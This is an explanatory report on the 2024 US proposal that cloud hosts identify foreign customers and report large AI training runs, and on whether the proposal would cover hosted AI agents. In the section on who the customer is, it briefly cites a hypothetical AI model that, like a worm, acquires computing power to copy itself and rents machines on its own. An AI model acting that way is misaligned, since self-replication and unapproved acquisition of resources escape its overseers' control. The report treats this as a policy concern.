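# Cloud Know-Your-Customer Rules and Deployed AI Agents

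## Cloud hosting, customer identification and how an AI agent runs

A know-your-customer (KYC) rule is a legal duty to establish who a customer is before or while serving them. Banks have been subject to such rules for decades. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed extending them to cloud companies, which rent out computing power. According to a summary by the law firm Steptoe, the proposal would have required these companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who used rented machines to train a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. Companies and individuals now also run trained models as agents, using software that puts the model in a loop and lets it take actions such as sending emails, buying things or writing and running programs. Much of this software also runs on rented machines. Could the law also require cloud companies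 to identify the customers who run agents?

A good deal depends on where an agent runs, and an agent seldom runs in one place.

### Renting computing power

A cloud company, or host, owns data centres and rents out the machines in them over the internet. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011) gives the definition that the US standards institute NIST uses, and *Evaluation of Cloud Computing Services Based on NIST SP 800-145* (Simmon, 2018) explains how to apply it. Under this definition, customers serve themselves, so they can rent a machine through a web page or a program without dealing with anyone at the host. A host that wants to check identities therefore has to build the check into the sign-up.

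NIST sorts cloud services into three models, according to how much the customer controls:

- Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) gives the customer processing, storage or networking on which to "deploy and run arbitrary software", operating systems included. The host keeps control of the physical machines and of the layer that divides them among customers.
- Platform as a service (PaaS) lets the customer bring an application, which the host then runs. The customer controls the application and perhaps some settings, but not the servers or the operating system.
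- Software as a service (SaaS) is the use of an application that the provider itself runs. The customer reaches it through a browser or through an application programming interface (API), a channel by which one program sends requests to another.

Simmon concedes that sorting services into these categories is "not always definitive", but lawyers still rely on them. The 2024 proposal applied to IaaS, meaning (in the wording that Steptoe quotes) products on which a customer can run software "that is not predefined". *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of how hosts could help to regulate AI, used nearly the same definition. It counted IaaS and the more flexible kinds of PaaS, and left out services that give access to a ready-made AI model, which it classed as SaaS. A model provider, meaning a company that serves a model's outputs through an API, is therefore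 not a host under that definition, however many machines it needs.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud rent out a full range of machines, starting with a small share of an ordinary processor. Other hosts, such as CoreWeave and Lambda, specialise in graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do the parallel arithmetic of AI far faster than ordinary processors. An agent may need ordinary processors, GPUs or both.

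When a reseller rents machines from a host and rents them out again, the host's customer is the reseller. The host may not know who the reseller's customers are, even though their software runs on its machines. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023), an early design for KYC at hosts, suggested that hosts look into such sub-tenants where relevant. Model providers can also be tenants of a host. Heim and colleagues point to the ties between OpenAI and Microsoft, and between Anthropic and both AWS and Google Cloud. A request to a model can therefore pass through two or three commercial relationships before it reaches a chip.

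### Training, inference and the agent's loop

Training, in which a model learns from data, and inference, in which a finished model produces outputs, make very different demands on a host's machines. Heim and colleagues described a frontier training run in 2024 as tens of thousands of AI chips working together at a fairly constant rate. Inference for millions of users can add up to as much computing, but a single answer may occupy only a few chips for a few seconds.

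Early proposals targeted training for this reason. Egan and Heim wanted the duty to start at a threshold of total computing, and suggested setting it at the amount used for models such as GPT-4, which by one estimate cost $50 million to train. Only a handful of models would have met that threshold at the time. They left inference out of their paper but noted that overseeing it might later become a policy tool. An agent is inference plus ordinary software, so nearly every agent would fall far below a threshold set for frontier training.

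The ordinary software is the harness, the program around the model that runs the loop, keeps the state and executes tool calls. A tool is anything the harness can operate for the model, such as a search engine, a mailbox or a command line. The model only turns text (or images) into more text. It cannot open a web page or send an email, and it keeps no memory from one request to the next unless the new request includes the earlier exchange.

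Suppose a small travel agency sets an agent to rebook a customer whose flight the airline has cancelled. The agency is the operator, the person or organisation that sets an agent running and controls the account it runs under. It has rented a small machine without a GPU from a host and installed the harness on it. When the airline's email arrives, the harness assembles a prompt from the agency's standing instructions, the email, and a description of each available tool. It sends the prompt over the internet to a model provider. The provider runs the model on GPUs and returns a few lines of text, in this case a request in a fixed format to search for flights to Oslo on Thursday.

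So far, everything has happened on the model provider's servers and the agency's rented machine. The harness then recognises the format and queries the airline's reservation system, which runs on the airline's own computers. The system returns eleven flights. The harness adds them to the task record and sends the whole record to the model provider again. The model then outputs a request to book the 14:05 flight. The harness places the booking, a payment company charges the card, and a mail company delivers the confirmation. A round or two later, the model returns a plain summary with no tool request, so the harness saves its log and stops.

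That errand used several companies' machines. The one the agency rented from its host passed text back and forth and did hardly any of the computing. The agent workload, meaning the computing that an agent causes on a host's machines, was about that of a modest website. Other agents create heavier workloads because they run programs on the rented machine itself, work for days, or start more agents to share a task.

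### Three arrangements

Agents reach a host's machines in many ways, but three arrangements cover most of the cases a rule would have to address. Arrangement B needs an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its weights (the learned numbers that make it up), so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy.

| Arrangement | Where the harness runs | Where the model runs | What the operator buys |
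|---|---|---|---|
| A: rented harness, model by API | A small machine rented from a host | The model provider's servers | A machine from the host, outputs from the model provider |
| B: everything on rented GPUs | GPU machines rented from a host | GPU machines rented from a host | Machines only |
| C: managed agent service | Machines that the host runs as part of the service | Usually the same service | A working agent, to which the operator adds instructions, tools and permissions |

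The travel agency uses arrangement A, so it is a customer of two companies. The host has the machine and its network connection, and the model provider receives the prompts. Arrangement B has no model provider. Only the host has a business relationship with the operator, and no other company routinely processes the prompts. Under arrangement C, the host supplies the harness as well as the machines, so it runs the loop itself. This makes the service closer to PaaS or SaaS than to simple machine rental, which matters for any law written around IaaS.

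Some agents escape all three. An operator can run the harness on a laptop and call a model provider from there, so only the model provider has an account to check. With an open-weight model and a good enough graphics card at home, an operator needs no account with a cloud host or a model provider. A duty on hosts does not cover such agents.

### What a bank does to know its customer

In banking, KYC consists of several duties. Egan and Heim list the main ones for US financial institutions: run a customer identification program, assess risks, examine risky customers more closely, identify beneficial owners, keep monitoring, and report suspicious activity.

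A customer identification program (CIP) is an institution's written procedure for collecting, verifying and storing its customers' identities. *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, in the US government's online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), generally requires a bank to obtain a customer's name, address, identification number (such as a taxpayer or passport number) and, for an individual, date of birth before opening an account. The bank can verify this information within a reasonable time after opening the account, either from documents (such as a passport or a company's articles of incorporation) or by other means, such as comparing the customer's answers with a credit agency's records.

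A bank needs only a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is, and it may fit its methods to its size and risks. It needs a procedure for customers it cannot verify, covering when to refuse the account, what the customer may do with it while verification is pending, and when to close it. It must also compare customers with official lists of known or suspected terrorists, and keep the identifying information for five years after the account closes. A provision relevant to resellers lets a bank rely on another financial institution's checks, but only if that reliance is reasonable, the other institution is federally regulated, and a contract requires it to certify each year that it does them.

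When a customer is a company, the bank must also identify its beneficial owners, because an investigator may learn very little from a company's name about who is behind it. FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026), guidance on customer due diligence from the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, defines beneficial owners as every individual who owns 25 percent or more of the company, directly or indirectly, plus one individual who controls or manages it. A company therefore has between one and five. A person's indirect shares are added together. In FinCEN's worked example, Betty is a beneficial owner because she holds 36⅔ percent of a customer, 20 percent through one company and 16⅔ percent through another, while Carl is not because he holds only 16⅔ percent, through a single company.

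Banks verify that the people a company names as its owners are real, but they need not investigate the ownership structure. They may rely on what the company's representative tells them unless they know facts that cast doubt on it. Until February 2026, banks had to identify the owners each time a company opened a new account. FinCEN now lets them do so only at the first account, and again if doubts arise or their own risk procedures call for it.

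Under eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, a bank must report a transaction of $5,000 or more if it has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime, that the customer is trying to evade the reporting rules, or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose. It normally has 30 days from first detecting the facts to file the report, and it may not tell the customer. Another ground for a report is that the transaction is "not the sort in which the particular customer would normally be expected to engage". A $200,000 transfer to a shipyard, for example, is routine for a ferry company but odd for a dentist, so a bank can apply this test only if it already has some idea of who the customer is and what they do for a living.

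### Who the customer is and what the customer does

US bank rules separate knowing who a customer is from knowing what the customer does. FinCEN's *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule* sets out four core requirements. Banks must establish identity by identifying customers and the beneficial owners of companies. To know what customers do, they must also understand the purpose of the relationship and monitor it for suspicious transactions. In guidance to banks, FinCEN and other agencies add that an identification program "standing alone" will not satisfy a bank's other duties, such as reporting suspicious activity. Steptoe's lawyers noted that the 2024 proposal mixed the two by putting procedures for detecting malicious cyber activity in what it called a customer identification program.

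A host learns who a customer is and what the customer's machine is doing from different records. Heim and colleagues treat identity verification, which draws on names, payment details and login addresses, separately from what they call workload classification, which draws on things like hardware use and network traffic. A host could verify the travel agency owner's identity perfectly, and hold a copy of her passport, without knowing that an agent was running on her machine, let alone what the agent was booking. A host may also notice that a rented machine is probing a hospital's network, and cut it off, but still have only a false name and a prepaid card to give to the police.

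Banks can link a customer's identity to the customer's activity more easily than cloud hosts can, because each transaction passes through the bank with an amount and a payee attached. A host has much less information about what its customers are doing.

This makes a large difference to how a rule for agents should be written. If every customer who rents a machine must prove their identity, the rule covers the travel agency even if the host knows nothing about agents. It also covers customers who run no agents, such as a florist with a website. A rule only for customers who run agents would exempt the florist, but it can't be applied until the host detects an agent or the customer declares one. The 2024 proposal used both designs. It called for hosts to identify foreign customers whatever they ran, but to report only on the training of certain large models.

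Agents also make it unclear who the customer is, which was mostly not a problem with training runs. Renting a machine requires no human contact with the host, so a harness with a payment card and the right tool can rent one by itself. In a 2023 footnote, Egan and Heim imagined an AI model that, like a computer worm, sought out more computing power in order to copy itself, and they wanted hosts to make sure that whoever gets access is a legitimate legal entity. Banking has a rule for agents in the legal sense, meaning people who act for others. According to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, which is guidance for US bank examiners, when an agent opens an account on behalf of another person, that other person is the customer, and the bank must collect that person's details. Applied to software, this principle would make the travel agency the customer for any machine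 that its agent rented. It doesn't cover Egan and Heim's worm, because the worm acts on nobody's behalf.

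## What the 2024 US proposal would have required of cloud providers

The 2024 proposal began as a measure against foreign hackers, and AI was added later. On 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021). According to the order, foreign attackers rent machines from US cloud providers, then move to other machines and destroy the evidence before investigators can obtain information through legal process. Foreign resellers make the attackers even harder to trace. The order, which does not mention AI, directed the Commerce Department to propose, within 180 days, a rule requiring US cloud providers to verify the identity of any foreign person who obtained an account.

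The proposal is based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which gives presidents wide powers over dealings with foreigners once they have declared a national emergency. In April 2015, President Obama declared one over malicious cyber activity from abroad, and Order 13984 added further steps to deal with it. Because of this legal basis, the proposal's duties concern foreign customers and don't cover a hacker in the United States who rents a server in his own name.

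The 180 days ran out in July 2021. In September, the Department of Commerce called for comments, as agencies sometimes do before proposing a rule. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), which had the same title as the order, drew 21 comments. The Department summarised them in the proposal itself, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), issued by its Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs US export controls. Commenters generally supported verifying all prospective customers, though some thought capable attackers would get round the checks. Hosts had no common practice. They normally asked for an email address and a means of payment, and each host decided what else to collect.

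On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI (Federal Register, 2023). Section 4.2(c) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to propose that cloud providers report foreign customers who train large AI models that could be used in cyberattacks. Section 4.2(d) gave it 180 days to propose that providers make their foreign resellers verify customers as well. The Department combined both proposals with the overdue identity rule in one document, which it filed on 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, and published on 29 January.

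The proposal has a preamble, in which the Department explains what it intends and asks for comments, followed by the draft regulations, numbered 7.300 to 7.310. The two do not always match. Where they differ, the regulations are the better guide because only they would have become binding.

### Which companies and which customers

The duties would have applied to any "U.S. IaaS provider", meaning any US person that offers an IaaS product. The definition covers a US company's foreign branches but, according to the preamble, not its foreign subsidiaries. US resellers count as providers themselves. The Department considered exempting small companies but decided against it because attackers could use an unregulated small host to reach the rest of the network.

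The Department took its definition of an IaaS product from Order 13984, including the test of software "that is not predefined". The definition covers free trials and applies whether a customer uses part of a shared machine or rents a whole one. The Department called it expansive and thought it would also capture content delivery networks (which keep copies of websites close to their visitors), proxy services, and services that translate web names into numerical addresses. It would not capture companies that only register web names.

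The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, objected that a definition this vague could cover almost any internet service into which users can type something. The wording itself is narrower than that, since filling in a web form is not running software. But the Department's own examples include domain name resolution, whose customers don't install software on the provider's machines either. If that service counts, it is hard to say what the definition excludes. This uncertainty also affects services that host agents.

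A customer is whoever contracts with the host for an account. A foreign customer is one who isn't a US person. US persons include citizens, permanent residents, companies organised under US law, and anyone located in the United States. Location alone is enough, so a French tourist in Chicago is a US person under the regulations while she is there.

When a customer is a company, the checks extend to its beneficial owners, defined as individuals who exercise substantial control over the company or own at least 25 percent of it. Suppose a woman in Denver owns 70 percent of a Delaware company and her brother in Lisbon, who has no US citizenship or residence permit, owns the other 30 percent. The company is a US person, but the provider has to verify the brother because he is a foreign beneficial owner. Banks name only one individual per company on the basis of control, while the proposal sets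 no such limit. It also leaves "substantial control" undefined, and the Department asked commenters what the phrase should mean.

### Checking a foreign customer

In its summary of the proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security likened the new customer identification programs to KYC requirements in other industries. Much of the wording follows the banking rules, but the process a customer goes through is different.

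Before renting a server to a small game studio in Lisbon, a host in Virginia would have had to establish that the studio was foreign, which it could do only by asking every applicant for some information. It could not simply have believed applicants who said they were American, because the proposed regulations required "reasonable due diligence" into the true identity of anyone who claimed to be a US person. The preamble states that hosts need not verify US customers, but a host that took this literally would have let in any foreign attacker who falsely claimed to be American. In practice, hosts would have had to check Americans to some degree.

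For a foreign customer, the host must then collect at least the following:

- the full legal name, or every name under which a company does business;
- a street address and the places from which the customer will use the service, plus, for a company, the country or state under whose law it exists and the names of its beneficial owners;
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number, an account number or a cryptocurrency wallet;
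- an email address and a telephone number;
- the internet protocol (IP) addresses from which the customer reaches or administers the account, with the date and time of each access.

The Department said in the preamble that hosts would collect these data from all customers, but the proposed regulations would have required them only for foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. For everyone else, each host would have decided what it needed to ask to tell Americans from foreigners. The difference matters a good deal for privacy, because under the preamble's description every American renting a server would have had to hand over the same details as the studio.

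The IP addresses fit poorly with the other items on the list. The proposal would have required providers to collect everything on it before opening an account, but hardly any of the logins that produce these addresses could take place until the account existed. This item is in effect a running log, and it would probably help an investigator more than the address a customer enters on the form, because customers create the log by using the service.

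The proposal would not have required providers to collect a customer's national identification number or date of birth. Order 13984 had called for an identification number, and US banks collect one, but the Department concluded from the comments that verifying such numbers would be unduly burdensome and unnecessary.

The host would then have to verify the customer's identity, by documents or other means, to the same "reasonable belief" standard that banks must meet. The proposed regulations do not specify which documents or databases to use, so each host would write its own procedures. If two founders each own 40 percent of the studio and an aunt owns the remaining 20, the host would have to verify the studio and both founders, but not the aunt unless she exercises substantial control.

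Unlike a bank, a host would have had to finish verifying a customer before opening an account. The proposal was unclear on this point, however, because it would also have required hosts to set terms for using an account during verification, such as restricted permissions or closer monitoring. The Department asked for comments on whether to allow this early access, which matters to a business whose customers expect a machine within minutes. The host's procedures would also have had to cover when to refuse or close an account, and how to help honest customers who failed the check or whose details a thief had used.

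Under the proposal, the host would have to keep the resulting records for at least two years after the customer last used the account or closed it, compared with five years in banking. The records would include a copy or description of each document the host relied on and an explanation of how it resolved any discrepancy. The host would have to protect the records, for example by encrypting them, and limit access to employees who need them. Customers would have to tell the host when they gain a new beneficial owner, and the host would have to recheck its customer information from time to time.

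### Annual certificates and the way out

Each year, a host would have sent the Department a certificate about its own program, but it would not have routinely sent its customers' files to the government. The certificate would have described the host's tools for verifying identities and for detecting malicious activity and large training runs. It would also have given the host's number of customers, a list of its foreign resellers, and the number of foreign customers' accounts that remained unverified. For each unverified account, the host would have given the date it opened the account and the date it would close it if verification kept failing. A new host would have had to file its certificate before serving any foreign customer.

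The Department could have requested a copy of a provider's written program, due within ten calendar days. It could also have assessed compliance, requested an audit, and recommended remedies. It expected to give existing providers a year from the final rule to comply.

The Secretary of Commerce could exempt a host from most of these requirements if it ran an Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program. Such a program lists red flags, which are patterns that suggest malicious activity, and sets out how the host will look for them and respond. Senior management or the board must approve it, and the host must train its staff and keep the red flags up to date. The Secretary would also consider whether the host voluntarily cooperated with police investigations and whether it joined an industry consortium for sharing threat data while protecting privacy. Before deciding, the Secretary would consult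 the Attorney General, the secretaries of defense and homeland security, and the Director of National Intelligence.

This exemption would have let a host stop identifying its foreign customers if it monitored their activity well enough. That could suit large hosts better than small ones, because large hosts already employ people to look for abuse. It remained unsettled how good a monitoring program would have to be to qualify. According to *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation*, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, was studying options for these programs with the Cyber Threat Alliance.

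An exempt host would still have to report training runs, and the reports would have to include the customer's name, address, payment details and IP addresses. The host would therefore still need to identify the customers who trained large models.

### Resellers

Resellers are a weak point in any rule of this kind because an attacker can rent through one and stay unknown to the host. The proposal would treat US resellers as hosts. Each would have to run its own program, but could adopt the one its supplier had already written.

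The Department has no comparable authority over foreign resellers, so the proposal makes the US host responsible for how its foreign resellers check their customers. The host must require each one to keep a written identification program that meets the same standards on verification and records. The host must also collect the reseller's information for the yearly certificate, send it to the Department, and produce the reseller's program within ten days of a request.

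If a host receives evidence that a reseller has no working program, or makes no good-faith effort to prevent malicious use, the host would have to take steps to close the reseller's account. The regulations require the host to end the relationship within 30 days only if it knows that the reseller has not fixed the problem, or if continuing to do business with it would otherwise increase the risk of malicious use, though the preamble gives the impression that the limit applies in every case. A reseller that fixes the problem could keep its account. Otherwise it would lose the account, and all its customers, including honest ones, would lose their machines at the same time. The Department asked hosts about the contractual difficulties this would cause.

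### Reporting training runs

Besides checking identities, a host would have had to report to the Department any transaction by, for or on behalf of a foreign person that led, or might lead, to the training of a large AI model whose capabilities could help in cyberattacks. The definition's examples of such capabilities include finding software vulnerabilities, choosing targets, and social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access.

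How large is large? The regulations contain no figure. They leave the technical conditions to later interpretive rules, a type of rule that agencies can usually issue without asking for comments first. Until the Secretary settled the conditions, Order 14110 supplied interim ones in section 4.2(c)(iii), which the Federal Register prints in full. A model met them if it needed more than 10^26 arithmetical operations and its training took place on a cluster with all of these features:

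- machines in a single data centre;
- network connections between them of over 100 gigabits per second;
- a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

A cluster of exactly that capacity, running at its theoretical maximum, would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real clusters run below that maximum and would take longer.

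Both conditions had to be met for the interim definition to apply to a cloud customer's model. Section 4.2(b) of the same order used almost identical figures to decide when AI developers and cluster owners had to report directly to the government, but there either one was enough. A model trained with more than 10^26 operations triggered a report, and so did a cluster of the stated size, whatever it was running. That section also set a much lower limit, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, which the cloud conditions did not include. Read literally, the interim conditions would have missed a model trained across several data centres if no single site had the required capacity.

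The proposal defines training as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power". This includes both a model's first training and later rounds, provided the model meets the technical conditions. It doesn't include running a finished model, as an agent does.

A host has to report a covered transaction only when it has "knowledge" of it, but the term is broader than in everyday speech. The Department took it from its export regulations, where it includes an awareness that something is highly probable. Evidence that a person consciously disregarded known facts, or wilfully avoided learning them, can establish such awareness. If a foreign start-up reserved 20,000 AI chips for three months and the host's sales team deliberately avoided asking why, the host would have trouble claiming ignorance. If a customer split the same work among many small accounts under different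 names, the host might have no knowledge and therefore no duty to report. The certificate helps counter this because it has to describe the host's procedures for identifying reportable customers, which presumes that the host has some.

The regulations give four examples of reportable transactions. In the simplest, a foreign company signs an agreement to train a qualifying model on a US host's machines. In another, a US company invests in a foreign company, pays partly in credits for its own computing service, and has reason to believe that the credits will go towards a qualifying model. In a third, a model falls below the technical conditions at first but turns out to meet them after training has begun, at which point the transaction becomes reportable. In the last, a US company trains a model for a foreign client on equipment in someone else's building, and the company doing the training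 must report, not the building's owner.

The host has 15 calendar days from the transaction, or from learning of it, to file a report. A foreign reseller reports to its host within 15 days, and the host passes the report on within 30 days of the transaction. Besides the customer's identity, the report covers the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, and the type of AI chip. It must also describe how the customer protects the finished model's weights, and list any security breaches in the past four years that exposed weights or source code. A host wouldn't normally know about these protections or breaches, so it would have to ask the customer, who would almost certainly realize that a report was being made. Banks ask much less of the people whose transactions they report.

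After filing the report, a host could have kept serving the customer without seeking permission. The Department could have asked follow-up questions, which the host would have had to answer within 15 days. If a foreign reseller failed to report, the host would first have had to notify it and request written proof that it had complied or fixed the problem. If the reseller still fell short, the host would have had to suspend service to the reseller until it gave adequate assurances.

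### Special measures and penalties

Verification and reports would supply information. To act on it, the Secretary could impose "special measures", which restrict the accounts that US hosts may open or keep. Order 13984 provided for two kinds:

- Measures against a person apply when a foreign person has shown a pattern of obtaining US cloud services for malicious cyber activity, or of offering services that others use for it.
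- Measures against a country apply when it has "any significant number" of foreign persons who do either of these things.

In both cases the Secretary could prohibit accounts altogether or attach conditions to them.

The measure against a country is much broader, since it could cut off everyone located there, including people who have never attacked anything. The proposal also doesn't say how many people make up "a significant number". The limits on the measure are procedural. The Secretary must consult the State, Treasury, Defense, Justice and Homeland Security departments and the Director of National Intelligence, and consider, among other things, the harm to legitimate business, the cost to US hosts, and whether the United States has a treaty with the country for help in criminal investigations. The determination must be in writing and unclassified, and two congressional committees must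 be notified of it within ten days. It lapses after 365 days unless the Secretary publishes an extension.

It is less clear when a measure would take effect. In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security said a determination would take effect 30 days after publication. Under the regulations, the measure would apply immediately, but hosts would not have to carry it out for 180 days. Order 13984 also has a 180-day delay, but it runs from the final identity rules, so that hosts would have time to set up their programs before the first measure. Read literally, the regulations would give the target of every new measure 180 days' notice, and attackers who change servers as quickly as the order describes would have moved by then.

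The penalties would have fallen mainly on hosts. Violations would have included failing to maintain a program, missing a certificate or report, keeping a non-compliant foreign reseller, and misleading the Department. The maximum civil penalty per violation would have been the greater of $250,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, so a violation involving a $10 million contract could have led to a $20 million penalty. For wilful violations, a court could have imposed a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The Department said in the preamble that it expected unintentional violations to lead to civil penalties.

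### Where the proposal stands

The comment period closed on 29 April 2024, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Another order, published in the Federal Register (2025) on 31 January, directed officials to review all agency actions under Order 14110 and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with a policy of sustaining US dominance in AI. The new order doesn't name the cloud proposal, but the parts of the proposal that came from Order 14110 fall within that review.

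Order 13984, which Trump had signed himself, remains in effect. The national emergency it is based on must be renewed every year, and Trump has renewed it twice since returning to office, in the Federal Register notices *Continuation of the National Emergency* (2025) and *Continuation of the National Emergency* (2026). The second notice, issued in March 2026, extends the emergency for a year beyond 1 April 2026, lists Order 13984 among the steps taken to address it, and marks Order 14110 as revoked. The parts of the proposal therefore have quite different legal standing.

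| Part of the proposal | Order that called for it | Does that order still stand? |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts verify foreign customers | 13984, section 1 | Yes |
| Foreign resellers verify their customers | 14110, section 4.2(d) | No, though 13984 has some bearing |
| Hosts report foreign training runs | 14110, section 4.2(c) | No |
| Special measures | 13984, section 2 | Yes |

The reseller duty is the one the Department might not be able to keep. Order 13984 calls for standards to verify any foreign person "acting as a lessee or sub-lessee", and a reseller's customer is a sub-lessee. The Department could argue that this wording is enough to support the duty, even though the detailed instructions for resellers came from Biden's order.

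No such argument is readily available for the training report. The draft regulations cite Order 13984 as authority and omit Order 14110, but Order 13984 is about identifying customers and deterring attackers, not training models. Section 4.2(e) of Order 14110 let the Secretary use emergency powers to collect these reports. The interim threshold of 10^26 operations ended with that order. To revive the report, the Department would need a new order, a new statute, or a generous reading of Order 13984.

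It is unclear whether the Department still plans to finish the identity rule. A search for the proposal's identifying number, RIN 0694-AJ35, finds no final rule, withdrawal or agenda entry. Such a search can miss things, however, and the federal regulatory agenda, where agencies list the rules they are working on, would be a more reliable source. Order 13984 directs the Department to propose an identity rule but sets no deadline for completing one, so the proposal could remain pending for years without anyone formally abandoning it.

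## Whether the 2024 proposal would cover a hosted agent

The 2024 proposal would have required a host to identify a foreign customer who ran an agent on its machines, but not normally to report the agent to the Commerce Department. The host would have had to identify any foreign person who applied for an account, whatever that person planned to run. It would have had to report a foreign person's transaction if it led, or could lead, to the training of a large AI model, but most agents use a model that someone else has already trained.

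The table applies the draft regulations to eight cases. The Department wrote the regulations with servers and training clusters in mind, so some of the answers are only the most likely reading.

| Case | Would anyone have to identify the operator? | Would the host have to report? |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign operator, harness on a cheap virtual server | Yes | No |
| Foreign operator, open-weight model on rented GPUs | Yes | No |
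| Foreign operator, managed agent service | Only if the operator can run software of its own choice | No |
| Foreign operator, model API and no rented machine | Probably not | No |
| Foreign operator whose agent fine-tunes a large model on rented GPUs | Yes | Possibly |
| US operator | Only enough to establish that it is American | No |
| Foreign operator renting from a foreign reseller | Yes, the reseller would | No |
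| Account that an agent opens by itself | The person or company it acts for, if foreign | No, unless the account is for training |

### The account and the training run

The Bureau of Industry and Security defined an account as "a formal business relationship established to provide IaaS products to a person". A customer is whoever contracts for one. Neither definition depends on what software the customer runs, so a host would verify the game studio in Lisbon in the same way whether it ran a website or an agent that handled players' refund requests. Consumer Choice Center, an advocacy group that opposed the proposal, read it this way too. In *Commerce Comment Letter CCC on Required KYC for Cloud Customers* (2024), it complained about the information people would have to give to run "a virtual machine, server, AI model, or more".

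The draft regulations also define an "AI system" broadly enough to include almost any agent, but the term appears in none of the duties. Their definition of AI, taken from an existing statute, covers systems that "use model inference to formulate options for information or action", as quoted in *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* (2024), a client note from the law firm Gibson Dunn. That is a fair description of an agent, but a host must report a transaction only if it involves training.

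Saving notes during an agent's ordinary work is probably not training, which the draft defines as any process by which a model learns from data. The studio's harness might save a note that a certain player prefers store credit, and add the note to the next prompt. This doesn't change the model's weights. The draft also treats a model as one component of a larger system, and the harness stores the note outside that component. There is some room for argument, because the definition doesn't mention weights and in everyday speech the agent has learned something.

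### Agents on rented machines

The cheapest arrangement, renting a virtual private server (a share of a physical machine that works like a separate computer), is the easiest to classify. The draft gives these servers as an example of a covered product and sets no minimum price, size or rental period. The companies that sell them are often small. i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) describes most of the trade group's members, which include web hosts, as small or medium-sized businesses.

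If the studio rented one of these servers for its harness, the host would have to log the IP addresses from which the studio's staff reached the account. The host would not have to log the websites the agent visited or the model provider it called, because the draft requires only addresses used for "access or administration".

The result is the same if the studio rents GPUs and runs an open-weight model on them. The host must verify the studio but has nothing to report, however capable the model is, because the model's developer trained it elsewhere. The amount of computing would also be far below the proposal's interim threshold of 10^26 operations. Eight chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second would take about 400 years to reach it.

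Very large rentals are harder to classify because a transaction is reportable if it "results or could result" in training. A cluster big enough to run agents for millions of people could also train a model, so on the widest reading the host would have to report the rental even if the customer planned only to run agents. The draft's examples suggest a narrower meaning, since in each one someone has agreed or intends to train a model. But BSA (2024), a trade association for software companies, commented that hosts lack the technical ability to tell what a customer is using large amounts of computing for. A cautious host might therefore report some large rentals that involved no training.

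Some operators also fine-tune their agent's model, training it further on a smaller set of data. If the studio did this every night with the day's conversations, it would be training a model under the draft's definition. Whether the host had to report it would depend on how the Department measured a large model. In the preamble, the Bureau said the technical conditions might include the computing used to "pre-train" a model, its first and largest round of training. A model that once met such a condition would always meet it, so one night's fine-tuning on eight chips could be reportable. If the Department counted only the computing in the new training run, the studio would be far below the threshold.

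The draft doesn't settle whether it would cover a hosted agent. A transaction can become reportable after it has begun, so a studio that at first only ran its model could trigger its host's duty to report by starting to fine-tune, once the host knew. BSA asked the Department to limit reports to foreign customers with access to a very large, defined amount of computing, and suggested 10^26 operations. That limit would exclude the studio's nightly fine-tuning. BSA acknowledged that it might also cover customers who used that much computing for something else. Running agents on a huge scale would be an obvious example.

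### Managed agents and model APIs

Whether a managed agent service is IaaS depends on whether the customer can run software that is "not predefined". The draft covers "managed" products, meaning those for which the provider handles some of the configuration or maintenance, but the customer must still be able to choose the software.

The Department received 522 comments, according to Akin Gump, and several commenters wanted a narrower definition. CTA (2024), a trade association for technology companies, asked the Department to exclude products such as content delivery networks and proxy services. BSA argued that the definition already appeared to exclude PaaS and SaaS, since their customers use a platform or an application that the provider has built, and asked the Department to say so explicitly. It also included "serverless" services, which run a customer's code on demand without the customer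 managing a server. BSA's reading is natural for SaaS but weaker for PaaS and serverless services, because their customers bring an application or code that the provider has not predefined.

The law firm Wilson Sonsini was less sure that the Department would respect even the SaaS boundary. It thought the wording suggested that business applications in the cloud were outside the rule, but warned that the Department might apply the rule to a wider range of companies because the preamble also includes proxy and domain name services. The Bureau gave grounds for this concern elsewhere in the preamble, where it said the definition includes every service in which the customer does not control the hardware but contracts with a third party for access to it. Read alone, that sentence describes almost everything sold as a cloud service, including managed agents.

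Agents make the boundary harder to draw because a customer can give a fixed piece of software an open-ended job. If the service offers only built-in tools, such as a mailbox and a calendar, the customer runs no software of its own and the service looks like SaaS. If customers can upload their own tools, it looks more like IaaS. A service whose agent writes programs and runs them on the provider's machines falls between the two, because the customer writes no code but can get almost any program running within minutes by describing it.

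A hosted agent that can run code probably should count, since the test is what the customer is "able to deploy and run". A provider could reply that its agent, not the customer, does the deploying. BSA's main reason for excluding PaaS and SaaS was that malicious actors pose little risk when they use predefined software. That is plausible for an online spreadsheet, but an agent that can run code gives an attacker much of what a rented server does.

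A model API is further from IaaS. The customer sends and receives text, and can't install anything on the provider's machines. If the studio ran its harness on an office laptop and called a US provider's model API, the proposal would probably not have required any company to identify the studio. The preamble's broad sentence about hardware could support the opposite reading, but that reading would leave the words "not predefined" with almost no effect.

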